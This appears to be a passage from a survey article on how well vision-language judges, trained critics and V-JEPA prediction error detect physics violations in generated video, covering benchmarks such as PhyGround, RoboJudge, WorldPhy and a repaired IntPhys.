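The lists also show which errors each judge can be made to score usefully. Momentum, trajectory and rigidity appear in 15 of the 16 lists, but impenetrability (solidity) appears in only five and buoyancy in only two. A long list does not guarantee accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.6V, both with extended reasoning, each have 18 physical concepts on their lists, but their correlations with people are 0.484 and 0.163.

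### Splitting a law into observable questions

A more direct approach is to tell the judge what to look for. *PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) rated 2,000 clips from eight generators on 13 physical laws, scoring each clip from 1 to 5 on two to four of those laws. For the VLM judges, it split each law into two or three questions about visible events. For gravity, the judges had to check whether any unsupported object hovers, anything heavy drifts down too slowly, or anything falls sideways. The human raters saw one general question per law.

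These sub-questions brought the average scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro closer to those of people:

| Domain | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no sub-questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid bodies | 2.95 | 1.76 | 2.29 |
| Fluids | 3.57 | 1.86 | 3.29 |
| Reflections and shadows | 3.62 | 2.64 | 3.28 |

The same checklist of questions moved the scores of two Qwen3.5 models further from people's in all three domains. On solid bodies, the gap between the 9-billion-parameter model's average score and people's grew from 47.8% to 55.6% of the human average, and the 27-billion-parameter model did no better. Gemini had been too strict and the Qwen models far too lenient. The checklist probably made all three more generous, perhaps because a judge that finds none of the listed violations gives a high score. That would bring a strict judge's scores closer to people's and move a lenient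 judge's further away, without making either better at detecting violations.

The measure can't settle this, because it compares averages. A judge that gives 5 to a clip people rate 1, and 1 to a clip they rate 5, matches their average exactly but would favour the wrong clip in best-of-N selection or GRPO.

In *PhyMetric*, Meng, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured correlation with people and also compared specific questions with a general one. They wrote eight yes-or-no questions for each scene, such as whether a tomato separates after the knife cuts it. GPT-5.4 got 73.9% of these right, but 49.3% when they replaced each question with a general one about plausibility. However, half the correct answers are yes and half are no, so a judge that answers the general question the same way each time will be right about half the time, however well it understands the clip.

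The correlations with human scores are more informative, and they are low. Replacing the general question with specific ones raised GPT-5.4's correlation from 0.121 to 0.216 but lowered Qwen3.5-9B's from 0.192 to 0.165. Adding a written description of what should happen in the scene raised the correlations to 0.250 and 0.201, respectively. Specific questions make it easier to see what a judge marked as wrong, but these results give little reason to expect that they will make its scores agree with people's.

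### Seeing, reasoning and judging

A judge may fail to detect what happens in a video, to identify why it is impossible, or to turn that information into a sensible score. *PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests 16 VLMs on each step separately, using real and generated videos. The table shows results for two newer models and their predecessors. The time-of-violation score is the overlap between the predicted and correct intervals, divided by the total time they cover together. If a fault lasts from second 2 to second 4 and the model predicts seconds 3 to 5, the score is 33%.

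| Task | GPT-5.2 | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing: spatial relations and interactions | 85.0% | 81.0% | 79.0% | 79.5% |
| Seeing: time of a violation | 42.1% | 53.0% | 46.6% | 54.9% |
| Reasoning: order of shuffled frames | 41.3% | 82.7% | 52.0% | 90.7% |
| Reasoning: what happens next | 48.1% | 46.7% | 48.1% | 58.5% |
| Judging: rank correlation with reference scores | 0.333 | 0.614 | 0.448 | 0.570 |
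| Judging: more plausible of two clips | 51.0% | 54.0% | 38.0% | 57.0% |

The newer models are much better at ordering frames and scoring single clips. Their correlations can't be compared with the lower ones in the study by Cao and colleagues, because Peng and colleagues included real videos and gave them all the top score of 5 without asking anyone to rate them. A model can therefore raise its correlation by recognising real footage.

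Models improved less at comparing two clips. They did best when one clip was real and the other generated, and substantially worse when both were generated, as they are in best-of-N selection and GRPO. They also tended to judge one of two real clips more plausible, when the right answer was that both were equally plausible.

Some models hardly used the scale. Qwen3-VL-8B and Kimi K2.5 gave most clips the top score, whether real or generated, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 tended towards the lowest. Kimi K2.5 had been among the better models at both perception and reasoning, so its weak scoring (a correlation of 0.285) probably has some other cause. A judge that hardly uses the scale is of little use in GRPO, because every advantage is zero when all the clips in a group get the same score.

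Still, these results don't show that the judges see well enough. The high scores for seeing are mostly on questions about where objects are and how they interact, and even the newest models are poor at identifying when a violation happens. The reasoning tasks also require the model to see the video correctly. Reka's experiment with written coordinates, which isolated the visual step better, suggests that extracting the motion is a large part of the problem.

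### The limits of human ratings

People often disagree about the same clips. Lin and colleagues removed 107 of their 459 raters for careless work, such as giving every clip the same score. When two of the remaining 352 raters had scored the same two clips, they agreed on which was better 73% of the time, excluding ties. Averages over many clips are much more stable. When the researchers split the 352 raters into random halves, the two halves ranked the eight generators almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93. The ratings are therefore much more reliable for ranking generators than for scoring a single clip, and a reward has to score single clips.

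Disagreement among raters also limits how closely any judge can match their ratings. If two independent sets of ratings for the same clips correlate at 0.6, for example, a judge that always gave the true average opinion would correlate with either set at only about $\sqrt{0.6}$, or 0.77. A correlation of 0.48 should be compared with a ceiling like that rather than with 1.

People also can't see some violations. Lin and colleagues left out heat conduction and electromagnetism because short clips don't show them clearly enough to rate. In *Physion-Eval*, untrained viewers were generally worse at spotting faults in light and heat than in solid objects. Many would probably also miss a fall that takes slightly too long.

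When a judge and the raters disagree, the raters may be wrong. In one *PhyGround* clip, a golden liquid pours over ice in a glass, and people gave its contact with the ice 4.7 out of 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 1, on the grounds that the liquid already in the glass never ripples and the stream disappears where it lands. In another clip, a chef pours from a bowl. People gave the flow a 5, but according to Gemini the bowl stays full. Lin and colleagues treat both as errors by Gemini. It may have invented these details. An average rating can't show whether it did, but the details are specific enough to check frame by frame.

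People and judges may also be rating different things. The prompt for another clip describes someone kicking a ball against a fence, but the clip shows no kick and no bounce. People gave it 1 for momentum, presumably because the expected event never happened, although a clip without a collision doesn't break any law about collisions. Gemini gave it 5, citing the direction of the bounce, which it may have taken from the prompt. Rewarding a generator with the human ratings would discourage it from leaving out difficult events, but those ratings mix physics with how well the clip follows the prompt.

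*Physion-Eval* compared untrained viewers with judges only on generated clips with clear, visible faults. This favours people, because other people had already seen those faults. Even so, the viewers were wrong about roughly a third of the third-person clips. The test included no clips whose faults only a measurement would reveal, so it doesn't show whether judges miss those as often as people do.

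## Critics trained to recognise physics violations

General-purpose VLMs are trained on few examples of impossible events, because most of their training video shows the real world. Developers have tried to fix this by training critics on clips labelled plausible or implausible. A critic trained this way can learn to detect violations, but it can also learn any other difference between the two groups of clips, such as the look of generated footage.

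### VideoCon-Physics and VideoPhy-2-AutoEval

*VideoPhy* (Bansal, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early critic of this kind, VideoCon-Physics. The researchers collected 688 short captions of everyday events, such as a bottle toppling off a table, and used twelve video generators to turn them into 11,330 clips. Fourteen people who had studied physics at high school gave yes-or-no ratings of whether each clip matched its caption and whether it obeyed everyday physics. The researchers used these clips and ratings to fine-tune VideoCon, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on real videos to check captions. On captions from outside its training data, the new critic scored 15 points higher than Gemini Pro Vision 1.5 at judging physics.

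However, the ratings also reflected image quality, because raters were instructed to fail a motionless scene on physics if the picture was grainy or speckled. A critic trained on these ratings could learn to treat grain as a physics violation.

Its successor, VideoPhy-2-AutoEval, rates physical common sense from 1 to 5 and was trained on about 3,000 clips, according to *RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026). Both critics still serve as baselines for newer ones, but they do badly on recent robot videos. In *WorldPhy* (November 2026), their scores had Pearson correlations of only 0.08 and 0.09 with people's scores. Unlike Spearman's rank correlation, Pearson's compares the scores themselves, not just their order.

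### TRAVL and ImplausiBench

Most VLMs divide each frame into patches and encode every frame separately, so nothing in the encoding connects a ball in one frame to the same ball in the next. Motamed, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TRAVL*, added that connection. After the image encoder has processed the patches, each patch exchanges information with the others in its frame, which should help to reveal duplicated or deformed objects. A tracking program called CoTracker then works out which patches in different frames lie on the same path, and each patch takes in information only from patches on its own path:

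$$y_i = \sum_{j:\,M_{ij}=1} w_{ij}\,v_j.$$

Here $y_i$ is the new description of patch $i$, $v_j$ is the content of patch $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is a weight that depends on how relevant patch $j$ is to patch $i$. $M_{ij}$ is 1 if the tracker puts both patches on the same path. Training changes only these added steps and the layer that passes their output to the language model.

This design is well suited to jumps and sudden changes of shape. It is less suited to a ball that never comes out from behind a screen, because trackers can lose hidden objects. In LLaVA-NeXT, one of the two adapted VLMs, the links also span only 4 to 16 frames.

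The training set has 3,482 clips. The plausible clips are all real: 198 recordings of physical experiments and 1,763 everyday videos. The implausible clips are all generated, and most of the new ones began from the first frame of a real experiment. Both groups have the same types of question, so a model can't infer the answer from the wording.

For testing, Motamed and colleagues built ImplausiBench, which pairs each of 150 real videos with a generated version that starts from the same frame and contains a clear violation. Both clips in a pair use the same question with seven possible answers: three describe plausible events, three describe implausible ones, and the last is "none of the above". The researchers gave the questions to language models without the videos and rewrote answers that the models could guess. GPT-4o still got about 22% right from the text alone, compared with 14.3% for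 random guessing. On an older test, *Impossible Videos*, it got 51.2% right without the videos, compared with 20% for random guessing.

In the main evaluation, each model gave a free-form explanation of whether a clip was plausible, and people checked the explanation against the video. The table shows the results for LLaVA-NeXT. The last column gives Youden's J, the measure used in *Physion-Eval*, for a separate yes-or-no test.

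| Version | Implausible clips explained correctly | Real clips explained correctly | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.3% | 98.7% | 8.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data | 34.0% | 45.3% | 28.6% |
| With links within frames only | 42.7% | 48.7% | 38.0% |
| Full TRAVL | 52.7% | 47.3% | 41.3% |

Before training, the model called almost everything plausible. After training, it was much better at telling real clips from implausible ones, but it rejected 43% of the real clips in the yes-or-no test. Its explanations were right about half the time overall, before and after training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no special training, correctly explained 41.3% of the implausible clips and all of the real ones.

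Linking patches along an object's path improved explanations of implausible clips by 10 points but raised J by only about 3. The linking seems to help the critic explain violations more than detect them. Some of the rise in J may also come from the critic recognising generated footage, although a critic that did this reliably wouldn't reject so many real clips.

### PhyDetEx and the problem of generated footage

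A critic can catch more violations just by rejecting more clips, including plausible ones. *PhyDetEx* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2025) produced this effect without any training, by telling the VLM InternVL2.5-26B that the clips were AI-generated. The share of implausible clips it caught rose from 65.2% to 90.5%, while the share of plausible clips it accepted fell from 78.0% to 51.5%. The paper concludes that the model has a latent understanding of physics that it fails to apply to videos it assumes are real. But J went from 43% to 42%, so the hint made the model stricter without making it better at telling plausible clips from implausible ones.

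Wang and colleagues trained their own critic, PhyDetEx, on pairs of real and generated videos. A language model rewrote the caption of each real video so that one event became impossible, and the generator HunyuanVideo made a clip from the new caption. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the 2,588 resulting pairs, in which the two clips have similar settings. PhyDetEx outputs a verdict on whether a video is physically plausible, along with an explanation.

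Their test set is harder to pass by recognising generated footage, because 102 of its 250 plausible clips are also generated. The 250 implausible clips are accidental failures of three small generators not used in training. Training raised the model's detection rate for implausible clips from 57.2% to 75.6% and its acceptance rate for plausible clips from 86.4% to 89.2%, so J rose from 44% to 65%.

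Of the 250 plausible clips, 148 are real and 102 are generated. PhyDetEx accepted 223 of the 250, so it must have accepted at least 75 of the generated clips and can't have been rejecting everything that looked generated. It could still have relied partly on picture quality, since Wang and colleagues describe the plausible generated clips as high-quality, and the implausible ones came from small, older models.

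Wang and colleagues then used PhyDetEx to rate seven generators on 50 prompts each. It classified 86% of Sora 2's clips and 72% of Veo 3.1's as plausible. The smallest Wan model scored 66%, higher than the 62% for a version ten times its size. The researchers attribute this to the simpler actions in the small model's clips, which offer fewer chances for mistakes. They also used PhyDetEx to choose training pairs for DPO, which raised the small Wan model's score for physical common sense on *VideoPhy* from 36.2 to 37.6.

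### RoboJudge: from general video to robots

A robot's world model has to predict contact correctly. For example, a gripper should close on a cup before the cup rises, and the cup should stay where the gripper leaves it. In October 2026, Ma and colleagues published a test of whether critics detect such errors. It contains 800 clips, made by ten generators, of robot grippers, robot hands and human hands performing tasks. People rated each clip from 1 to 5 for physical adherence, which covers the hand or gripper, the scene and the contact between them. They separately rated how well the clip followed its instruction.

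Critics trained on general video did poorly on physical adherence. The correlation with people's ratings was 0.10 for VideoCon-Physics and 0.15 for VideoPhy-2-AutoEval. PhyJudge-9B, from the developers of *PhyGround*, did best among the critics built to judge physics, at 0.42. One likely reason for the poor results is that the general-video critics' training included few scenes of this type. Ma and colleagues count only 11 among the 3,397 clips in VideoPhy-2's test set. The faults are also often small and brief, such as a sticker that duplicates or a cloth that abruptly changes shape.

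Training for robotics wasn't enough either. Seven VLMs built for robotics and trained to understand such scenes had correlations of 0.26 or less. Large general-purpose models did much better without specialised training. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 0.61 and GPT-5.5 reached 0.49.

A measure that does not assess physics also beat most of the specialised critics. It uses an image network called DINO to compare every frame with the one before it and with the first frame, so a frozen clip would get a perfect score. Its scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.39, while picture quality, as measured by a program called MUSIQ, correlated at only 0.08. People's ratings on this test therefore have little to do with picture quality, but a critic could match them fairly well by rewarding stability.

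Ma and colleagues then trained their own critic, RoboJudge-9B, on 12,351 videos. Three VLMs proposed scores, and human annotators corrected them and noted their evidence. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on these examples, then applied GRPO with a reward of 1 when the model's score exactly matched the reference and 0 otherwise. The correlation between its physical adherence scores and human scores rose from 0.379 to 0.645, with nearly all of the gain coming from the initial fine-tuning.

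The headline result is an overall correlation of 0.719, which is 0.089 higher than Gemini 3.7 Flash's, but this figure combines physics with instruction-following. On physics alone the lead is 0.034, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.011 to 0.078, so the two may be equally good. Part of Gemini's overall deficit arises because it scored 65.5% of the clips lower than people did on physics but was closer to them on instructions, and mixing two sets of scores with different offsets lowers the correlation. A constant offset would not affect best-of-N selection or GRPO.

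RoboJudge-9B also improved somewhat on general video. Its correlation with people's judgements on VideoPhy-2 rose from 0.179 before training to 0.346 after. On *Physion-Eval*, J rose from 5.6% to 10.5% after fine-tuning, then fell to 9.3% after GRPO. Untrained viewers scored at least 24.9% in that benchmark's own tests.

Ma and colleagues used the critic to rank 17 generators. LingBot Video had the highest physics score, 3.96, but scored only 2.64 for following instructions, because its motion was often plausible even when it failed the task.

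### WorldPhy: seven separate judgements

*WorldPhy* replaces the overall rating with seven yes-or-no judgements. Six concern physics, and the seventh is whether the video followed the instruction. Four annotators with experience in robotics judged clips from three generators: Cosmos 3 Nano, MiniMax H3 and Seedance 2.0. GPT-6 Astra then wrote a reason for each violation the annotators marked, and they checked its reasons. This produced more than 12,000 judgements, most of which were used to train the critic, WorldPhyReward. Like RoboJudge-9B, it was trained from Qwen3.5-9B.

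The test uses 1,400 judgements of 200 other clips. Always answering "no violation" would be right 56.4% of the time. The table shows the percentage of judgements that matched people's.

| Judgement | WorldPhyReward | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects keep their number and identity | 75.8 | 70.5 | 71.5 |
| Shapes suit the materials | 76.7 | 72.5 | 65.2 |
| Joints and connections hold | 79.3 | 76.0 | 73.7 |
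| Solid things don't overlap | 78.8 | 72.3 | 66.2 |
| Contact explains the motion | 69.5 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Support and motion are plausible | 65.8 | 69.0 | 60.8 |
| The video follows the instruction | 69.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Overall | 73.7 | 71.1 | 66.8 |

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48.1%, but the scoring program couldn't parse a quarter of its replies and counted them as wrong. About 64% of the remaining replies were correct.

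WorldPhyReward's lead over Gemini is largest for overlap, identity and shape, where faults are often visible in a single frame or by comparing two. The two are level on contact, and Gemini does better on support and motion, where judging a video requires working out what is holding an object up or making it move. Training has therefore helped least with judgements about forces and causes.

The critic sometimes gets these right. In one clip, a spoon rises from a counter and moves with a gripper even though one jaw isn't touching it. WorldPhyReward flagged the gap and the unsupported lift, as people had, while GPT-6 Astra described the gripper as closing around the spoon. Much of the critic's accuracy comes from giving violations extra weight in training. With equal weights, it would have scored 66.8%, the same as GPT-6 Astra.

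Existing reward models matched people's physical judgements much less closely than WorldPhyReward did. WorldPhyReward's total for the six judgements had a correlation of 0.617 with people's total, compared with 0.427 for RoboJudge-9B, the next best, and 0.085 for VideoReward, which was trained on general human preferences. In one clip, a robot's fingers flatten as it lets go of a whisk, but RoboJudge-9B gave the clip full marks for physics, and its output included the statement that no fingers deformed.

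The developers also tested the critic on pairs of clips made for the same task. People chose the clip they preferred or said they had no preference, and the clip with the higher total over all seven judgements counted as the critic's choice. The critic matched people on 39 of 50 pairs from the three generators in its training data, and on 38 of 50 pairs from other generators, including Kling 3.0 and HunyuanVideo. RoboJudge-9B matched people on 24 and 28 pairs, respectively.

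With only 50 pairs, the 95% interval around the second result runs from about 63% to 86%, so the test could easily miss a drop of ten points. The test also counts a tie as correct only when people had no preference, which disadvantages critics with finely graded scores because they rarely produce exact ties.

### Judging answers instead of videos

*PhyCritic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to compare two written answers to a question about a physical scene, rather than to recognise physics violations. In one example, a tray of potatoes is in an oven with the door closed, and the question is what to do next. The two answers are to press the start button and to push the tray further in.

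PhyCritic first answers the question itself, then uses its answer to judge two other responses. Training raised its accuracy on the researchers' benchmark from 51.6% to 68.0%, and leaving out its own answer lowered that to 64.4%. The correct choice is always the response with the right final answer, and the benchmark never tests whether the footage is physically possible, so these scores don't measure how well PhyCritic would detect violations in generated video.

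### What transfers to new generators and scenes

The table compares the video critics. Correlations, J and matched preferences measure different things, so only figures of the same type can be compared, and even those come from different tests.

| Critic | Training data | Test data | Test generators unseen? | Agreement on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCon-Physics | Rated clips of everyday events | *WorldPhy*, 200 robot clips | Yes | Correlation 0.08 |
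| VideoPhy-2-AutoEval | About 3,000 general clips | *WorldPhy*, 200 robot clips | Yes | Correlation 0.09 |
| TRAVL (LLaVA-NeXT) | 3,482 real and generated clips | ImplausiBench, 300 clips | Some | J 41% |
| PhyDetEx | 2,588 pairs of real and generated clips | 500 real and generated clips | Yes | J 65% |
| RoboJudge-9B | 12,351 clips of robots and hands | 800 clips of robots and hands | No | Correlation 0.645 (physics) |
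| RoboJudge-9B | Same | *WorldPhy*, 200 robot clips | Two of three | Correlation 0.427 |
| WorldPhyReward | Over 10,000 judgements of robot clips | *WorldPhy*, 200 robot clips | No | Correlation 0.617 |
| WorldPhyReward | Same | 50 pairs of robot clips | Yes | 76% of preferences |

PhyDetEx and WorldPhyReward both did well on generators they hadn't trained on, so a trained critic isn't necessarily limited to the generators it has seen. But although the second set of WorldPhyReward's test pairs came from new generators, the model had probably seen the scenes before, because its training clips and test pairs draw on the same 300 starting images and instructions. RoboJudge-9B's own test used new starting scenes, but all ten generators had appeared in its training.

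The hardest test of transfer is therefore RoboJudge-9B on *WorldPhy*, where the scenes, the annotators and two of the three generators were new. Its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.645 to 0.427. Some of that drop may reflect the different rating systems, since *WorldPhy* adds up six yes-or-no judgements while RoboJudge-9B gives one overall score. Even so, its training on robot videos partly carried over to these new ones, and it did far better on the same clips than the general-video critics, whose training on everyday events hardly carried over to robots at all.

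None of these tests used clips from a generator trained on the scores of the critic being tested, so they don't show how accurate the critics would be on such clips.

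## Prediction error as a measure of physical surprise

A prediction-error critic learns from unlabelled video, so it can't copy the habits of human raters, and its training doesn't equate generated footage with bad physics. But a clip can be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to physics. Most of the evidence comes from V-JEPA, a family of models from Meta. The second generation, V-JEPA 2, was trained on more than ten times as much video as the first. Yuan and colleagues use it as a critic to choose among generated clips.

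### How V-JEPA 2 scores a clip

V-JEPA 2 consists of an encoder and a predictor. The encoder divides a clip into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, each two frames deep, and converts each block into a list of numbers, called its features. In training, the encoder receives a clip with large regions missing, and the predictor predicts the features of those regions. A second encoder computes the correct features from the complete clip. Its weights are a running average of the first encoder's weights, so it changes slowly. Without this arrangement, the networks could reach zero error by giving every block the same features. Predicting features instead of pixels lets the model ignore unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree.

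To measure surprise, researchers give the encoder only the opening frames and have the predictor supply the features of later ones. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, write the score as

$$S = d\big(p(f_C(x)),\, f_T(x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the clip, $f_C(x)$ contains the features of the part the model receives (the context), and $f_T(x)$ contains the features that the second encoder computes for the part to be predicted (the target). The predictor is $p$, and $d$ is a distance, which for V-JEPA 2 is the average absolute difference. If the predicted features were 0.2 and 0.5 and the target features were 0.6 and 0.4, the score would be the average of 0.4 and 0.1, or 0.25. Some world models also give the predictor an action, such as a robot's next movement.

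Sliding a short window along the clip gives a series of scores. The average score works better for matched pairs, while the maximum works better for single clips because it picks out the most surprising moment.

### The case for surprise

If a screen falls and the ball that was behind it is gone, a model trained on real video should have predicted the features of a scene with the ball in it, so its prediction error should rise sharply.

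The first V-JEPA seemed to confirm this. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* reported that the model's prediction error identified the impossible clip in 98% of matched pairs from the public part of IntPhys, the predecessor of IntPhys 2. A version with only 115 million parameters scored over 85%, and one trained on only 128 hours of video scored over 70%. By comparison, a well-known model that predicts pixels did only slightly better than chance, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). On the hidden test set, V-JEPA matched or beat people recruited online. Villar-Corrales and colleagues list its published accuracy under the benchmark's official scoring as 99.7% to 100%.

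V-JEPA did much worse on other benchmarks, scoring 66% on GRASP, which uses simulated scenes, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses real footage. On GRASP, it did clearly better than untrained networks at permanence, continuity, support, gravity and inertia, but not at constant colour, solidity or collisions.

Scores like these can support three different claims: that the model's features contain information about whether an event is possible, that its error rises because an event is impossible, and that its error ranks clips correctly or separates possible from impossible ones at a fixed threshold. A critic has to meet the third claim, and the first two are not enough. For example, a network might well encode that a ball has vanished while its error mostly reflects something else in the picture.

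### The splice in IntPhys

In November 2026, Villar-Corrales and colleagues reported that IntPhys contains cues that reveal the correct answer. Its designers rendered the scenes in matched sets of four clips, two possible and two impossible. In a set about permanence, one possible clip might show one object throughout, while the other shows two. To make the impossible clips, the designers joined the beginning of each possible clip to the end of the other, so that one object becomes two behind a screen, or two become one.

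That event was meant to be the only difference between the clips in a pair. But each render has its own faint noise, of one or two grey levels out of 255, and the noise changes at the join. If a screen hides the violation, the noise changes seconds before the screen falls and reveals what happened.

To test how much this reveals, the researchers wrote a detector that does not model objects, motion or physics. It finds the first frame where the two clips in a pair differ, and picks the clip whose static background changes more at that frame as the impossible one. It was right on 6,468 of 6,480 pairs, or 99.8%. In the other 12, the clips are identical or differ only in the last four frames, which none of the tested models read, so 99.8% is the highest score possible.

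A prediction-error critic can readily pick up this cue because the new noise doesn't match what came before. The researchers' world model, AVJ-WM, scored 99.4% on the original benchmark, and in their examples its error jumped at the splices rather than at the physical events. The developers of the first V-JEPA had checked for low-level shortcuts by running untrained networks, which scored only about 51% on IntPhys. That check missed the splices, presumably because a network has to learn to predict video before such a small change stands out in its error.

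The official scoring makes the join count for even more. Call the halves of one possible clip $A_1$ and $A_2$, and those of the other $B_1$ and $B_2$. The scoring compares the two impossible clips together with the two possible ones:

$$\big[S(A_1B_2) + S(B_1A_2)\big] - \big[S(A_1A_2) + S(B_1B_2)\big].$$

Each half appears once in each bracket, so whatever makes a half hard to predict largely cancels out, leaving mostly the effect of the join. This doesn't happen within a single pair, such as $A_1A_2$ and $A_1B_2$, because the endings differ, and one with two objects may be harder to predict than one with a single object. V-JEPA 2.1, a later release, scored 100% on the original benchmark with the official scoring, but 95.0% with the same settings when it had to pick the impossible clip in each pair.

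### Scores on the repaired clips

Villar-Corrales and colleagues repaired the benchmark by editing the impossible clips. Wherever a pixel was within three grey levels of the same pixel in the matching possible clip, they replaced it with the pixel from the possible clip. This removed the change in noise and kept the physical event. They called the result IntPhys v1.1 and tested Meta's released models on both versions, counting how often the impossible clip in a pair had the higher error. The table shows the percentages, with separate results for the three principles in v1.1.

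| Model (parameters) | Original | v1.1 | Permanence | Constant shape | Continuity | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 (0.3 billion) | 70.3 | 58.4 | 59.5 | 51.8 | 64.0 | 52.6 |
| V-JEPA 2 (0.6 billion) | 87.3 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 52.6 | 83.4 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 (1.0 billion) | 64.3 | 64.7 | 67.3 | 53.9 | 73.0 | 51.8 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 (1.8 billion) | 92.4 | 64.6 | 58.4 | 61.8 | 73.6 | 47.2 |

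Guessing would give about 50% in every column. Three of the four models lost 12 to 28 points when the noise cue disappeared. The billion-parameter V-JEPA 2, which had the lowest score on the original clips, hardly changed, so it probably never relied on the cue.

The repair doesn't explain the whole difference between the published 99.7% to 100% and the new 58% to 69%. The published figure is for the first V-JEPA and uses the official method, which scores four clips together. The new figures are for later models, compare clips within pairs, and depend on settings that the researchers chose on v1.1's development pairs. The splice probably produced the first V-JEPA's near-perfect result, given how far V-JEPA 2.1's score fell, but this is an inference because the researchers' table has no v1.1 score for the first V-JEPA.

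Prediction error still carries some signal after the repair. All four models score above chance on permanence and continuity, and the 0.6-billion-parameter V-JEPA 2 gets 83.4% of the continuity pairs right. On constant shape, every model except V-JEPA 2.1 scores close to chance. AVJ-WM, also scored on its prediction error alone, has the highest overall score, 70.8%.

On IntPhys 2, whose scenes are much more complex, that signal disappears. All four models score within about four points of 50%, which is where guessing would usually land with 506 pairs. GPT-6 Astra scores 77.4% on the same benchmark, even though, according to Villar-Corrales and colleagues, it was tested in a harder setting where the clips aren't paired. The newest VLMs are therefore well ahead of V-JEPA's prediction error on this test, whereas in early 2025 VLMs were near chance on IntPhys and V-JEPA appeared to have solved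 it.

V-JEPA 2.1 scores 80.6% on the continuity part of InfLevel, while the three V-JEPA 2 models score between 45.4% and 63.4%. Every model is at chance on solidity and gravity, but those clips require more memory than the models have. The task is impossible without remembering an introductory scene that shows what the objects are like.

### Unusual motion or impossible physics

An above-chance score on repaired clips doesn't show what the prediction error responds to. An object that teleports violates continuity, but it also produces a pattern of motion that is rare in real footage, and either could raise the error. Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, separated the two by flipping and reversing clips from GRASP and IntPhys. A possible clip stays possible when flipped left to right, but if gravity or momentum plays a part,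 it becomes impossible when flipped upside down or played backwards. All three changes preserve the statistics of the motion.

On GRASP, V-JEPA's prediction error was higher for upside-down and reversed clips but not for mirrored ones, as it should be for a physical critic. On IntPhys, it was higher only for the mirrored clips. Mirroring a clip does not change the direction of gravity, so gravity cannot explain that increase. The same model can therefore appear to have learned physics on one benchmark but not on another, so a good score on a single benchmark is weak evidence that it has.

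### A ball, a platform and a gap

Hristov and colleagues, also in November 2026, designed an experiment in which the same motion is possible in one setting and impossible in another. A simulated ball falls towards a platform that is either solid or has a gap in it. The ball then either stops at the height of the platform, which is possible only if the platform is solid, or keeps falling to a lower height, which is possible only if there is a gap.

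The test used 256 versions of the scene, with different ball sizes, positions, colours and cameras. V-JEPA 2 received the first second of each four-second clip, which ends about 0.2 seconds before the ball reaches the platform, and had to predict the rest. In each version, the stopping clip and the falling clip with the same platform share that first second, so the model's prediction is identical for both and only the outcome differs.

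The researchers also tested whether a single error threshold could separate possible from impossible clips. They set the threshold using 24 other versions of the scene and flagged every clip with an error at or above it. The table shows the results for V-JEPA 2.

| | Solid platform | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Ball stops** | Possible: 100% flagged | Impossible: 99.2% flagged |
| **Ball falls** | Impossible: 54.3% flagged | Possible: 37.9% flagged |

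Stopping had a higher average error than falling in both settings, by 0.0067 on the solid platform and by 0.0069 over the gap. The impossible clip therefore had the higher error over the gap, where stopping is impossible, but the lower error on the platform, where falling is impossible. If the error tracked physics, the impossible clip would have had the higher error in both settings.

Averaging the two settings isolates any effect of impossibility itself. The impossible clips scored 0.0069 higher in one setting and 0.0067 lower in the other, so the average effect is slightly less than 0.0001. The effect of the trajectory, about 0.0068, is nearly 80 times as large. This may be because V-JEPA 2 predicts that a falling ball will keep falling, whatever is beneath it.

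The threshold flagged about 69% of the possible clips. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to possible and impossible clips, was 53.9% overall, but 80.7% in scenes with a gap and 27.1% in scenes with a solid platform. A benchmark with only the gap scenes would have suggested that V-JEPA 2 understands support fairly well.

Ranking fails in the same way. When a random clip of a ball stopping on the solid platform is compared with a random clip of a ball passing through it, the second clip has the lower error about 92% of the time. Best-of-N selection with such a critic would favor clips in which the ball passes through the platform.

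The experiment shows that a violation doesn't reliably raise the error, even when the possible and impossible clips have the same beginning. It covers only one kind of simulated scene, with restricted cameras, colours and lighting, so it doesn't show how often the error is lower for impossible events in ordinary video. The solid platform also looks different from the one with a gap and casts different shadows, so comparisons between columns of the table are less well controlled than comparisons within a column.

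### Colour and stillness

Hristov and colleagues shifted the colours in some of the clips, either throughout or from the first predicted frame onwards, without changing the physics. When the shift covered the whole clip, the reversal between platform and gap persisted and balanced accuracy fell slightly, to 52.4%. Balanced accuracy was 51.5% when the shift began at the first predicted frame.

They also tested a smaller V-JEPA 2 on 192 simulated videos from the Physion++ dataset, which show colliding objects, falling dominoes and objects pushed through water. When they repeated a single frame throughout a 16-frame window, the average error was higher than for the original footage, even though a frozen picture ought to be the easiest thing to predict. In the average video, about 84% of the original windows had an error no higher than that of their frozen versions. Perfectly still video may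 be so rare in the training data that the model predicts it badly.

Shifting the hue or darkening the picture throughout a clip lowered the error. If that held for generated footage, a generator could raise its reward by making the same changes. However, these tests used a different version of the score, in which the encoder processes the whole window before the predictor receives some of the features. The frames to be predicted can therefore influence the prediction, so the results may not apply to a critic that only receives the opening frames.

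Prediction error tends to rise with motion. In an exploratory check of 273 segments from ten of these videos, its correlation with the amount of change between frames was 0.60. But six of the ten videos contained an almost still segment with high error.

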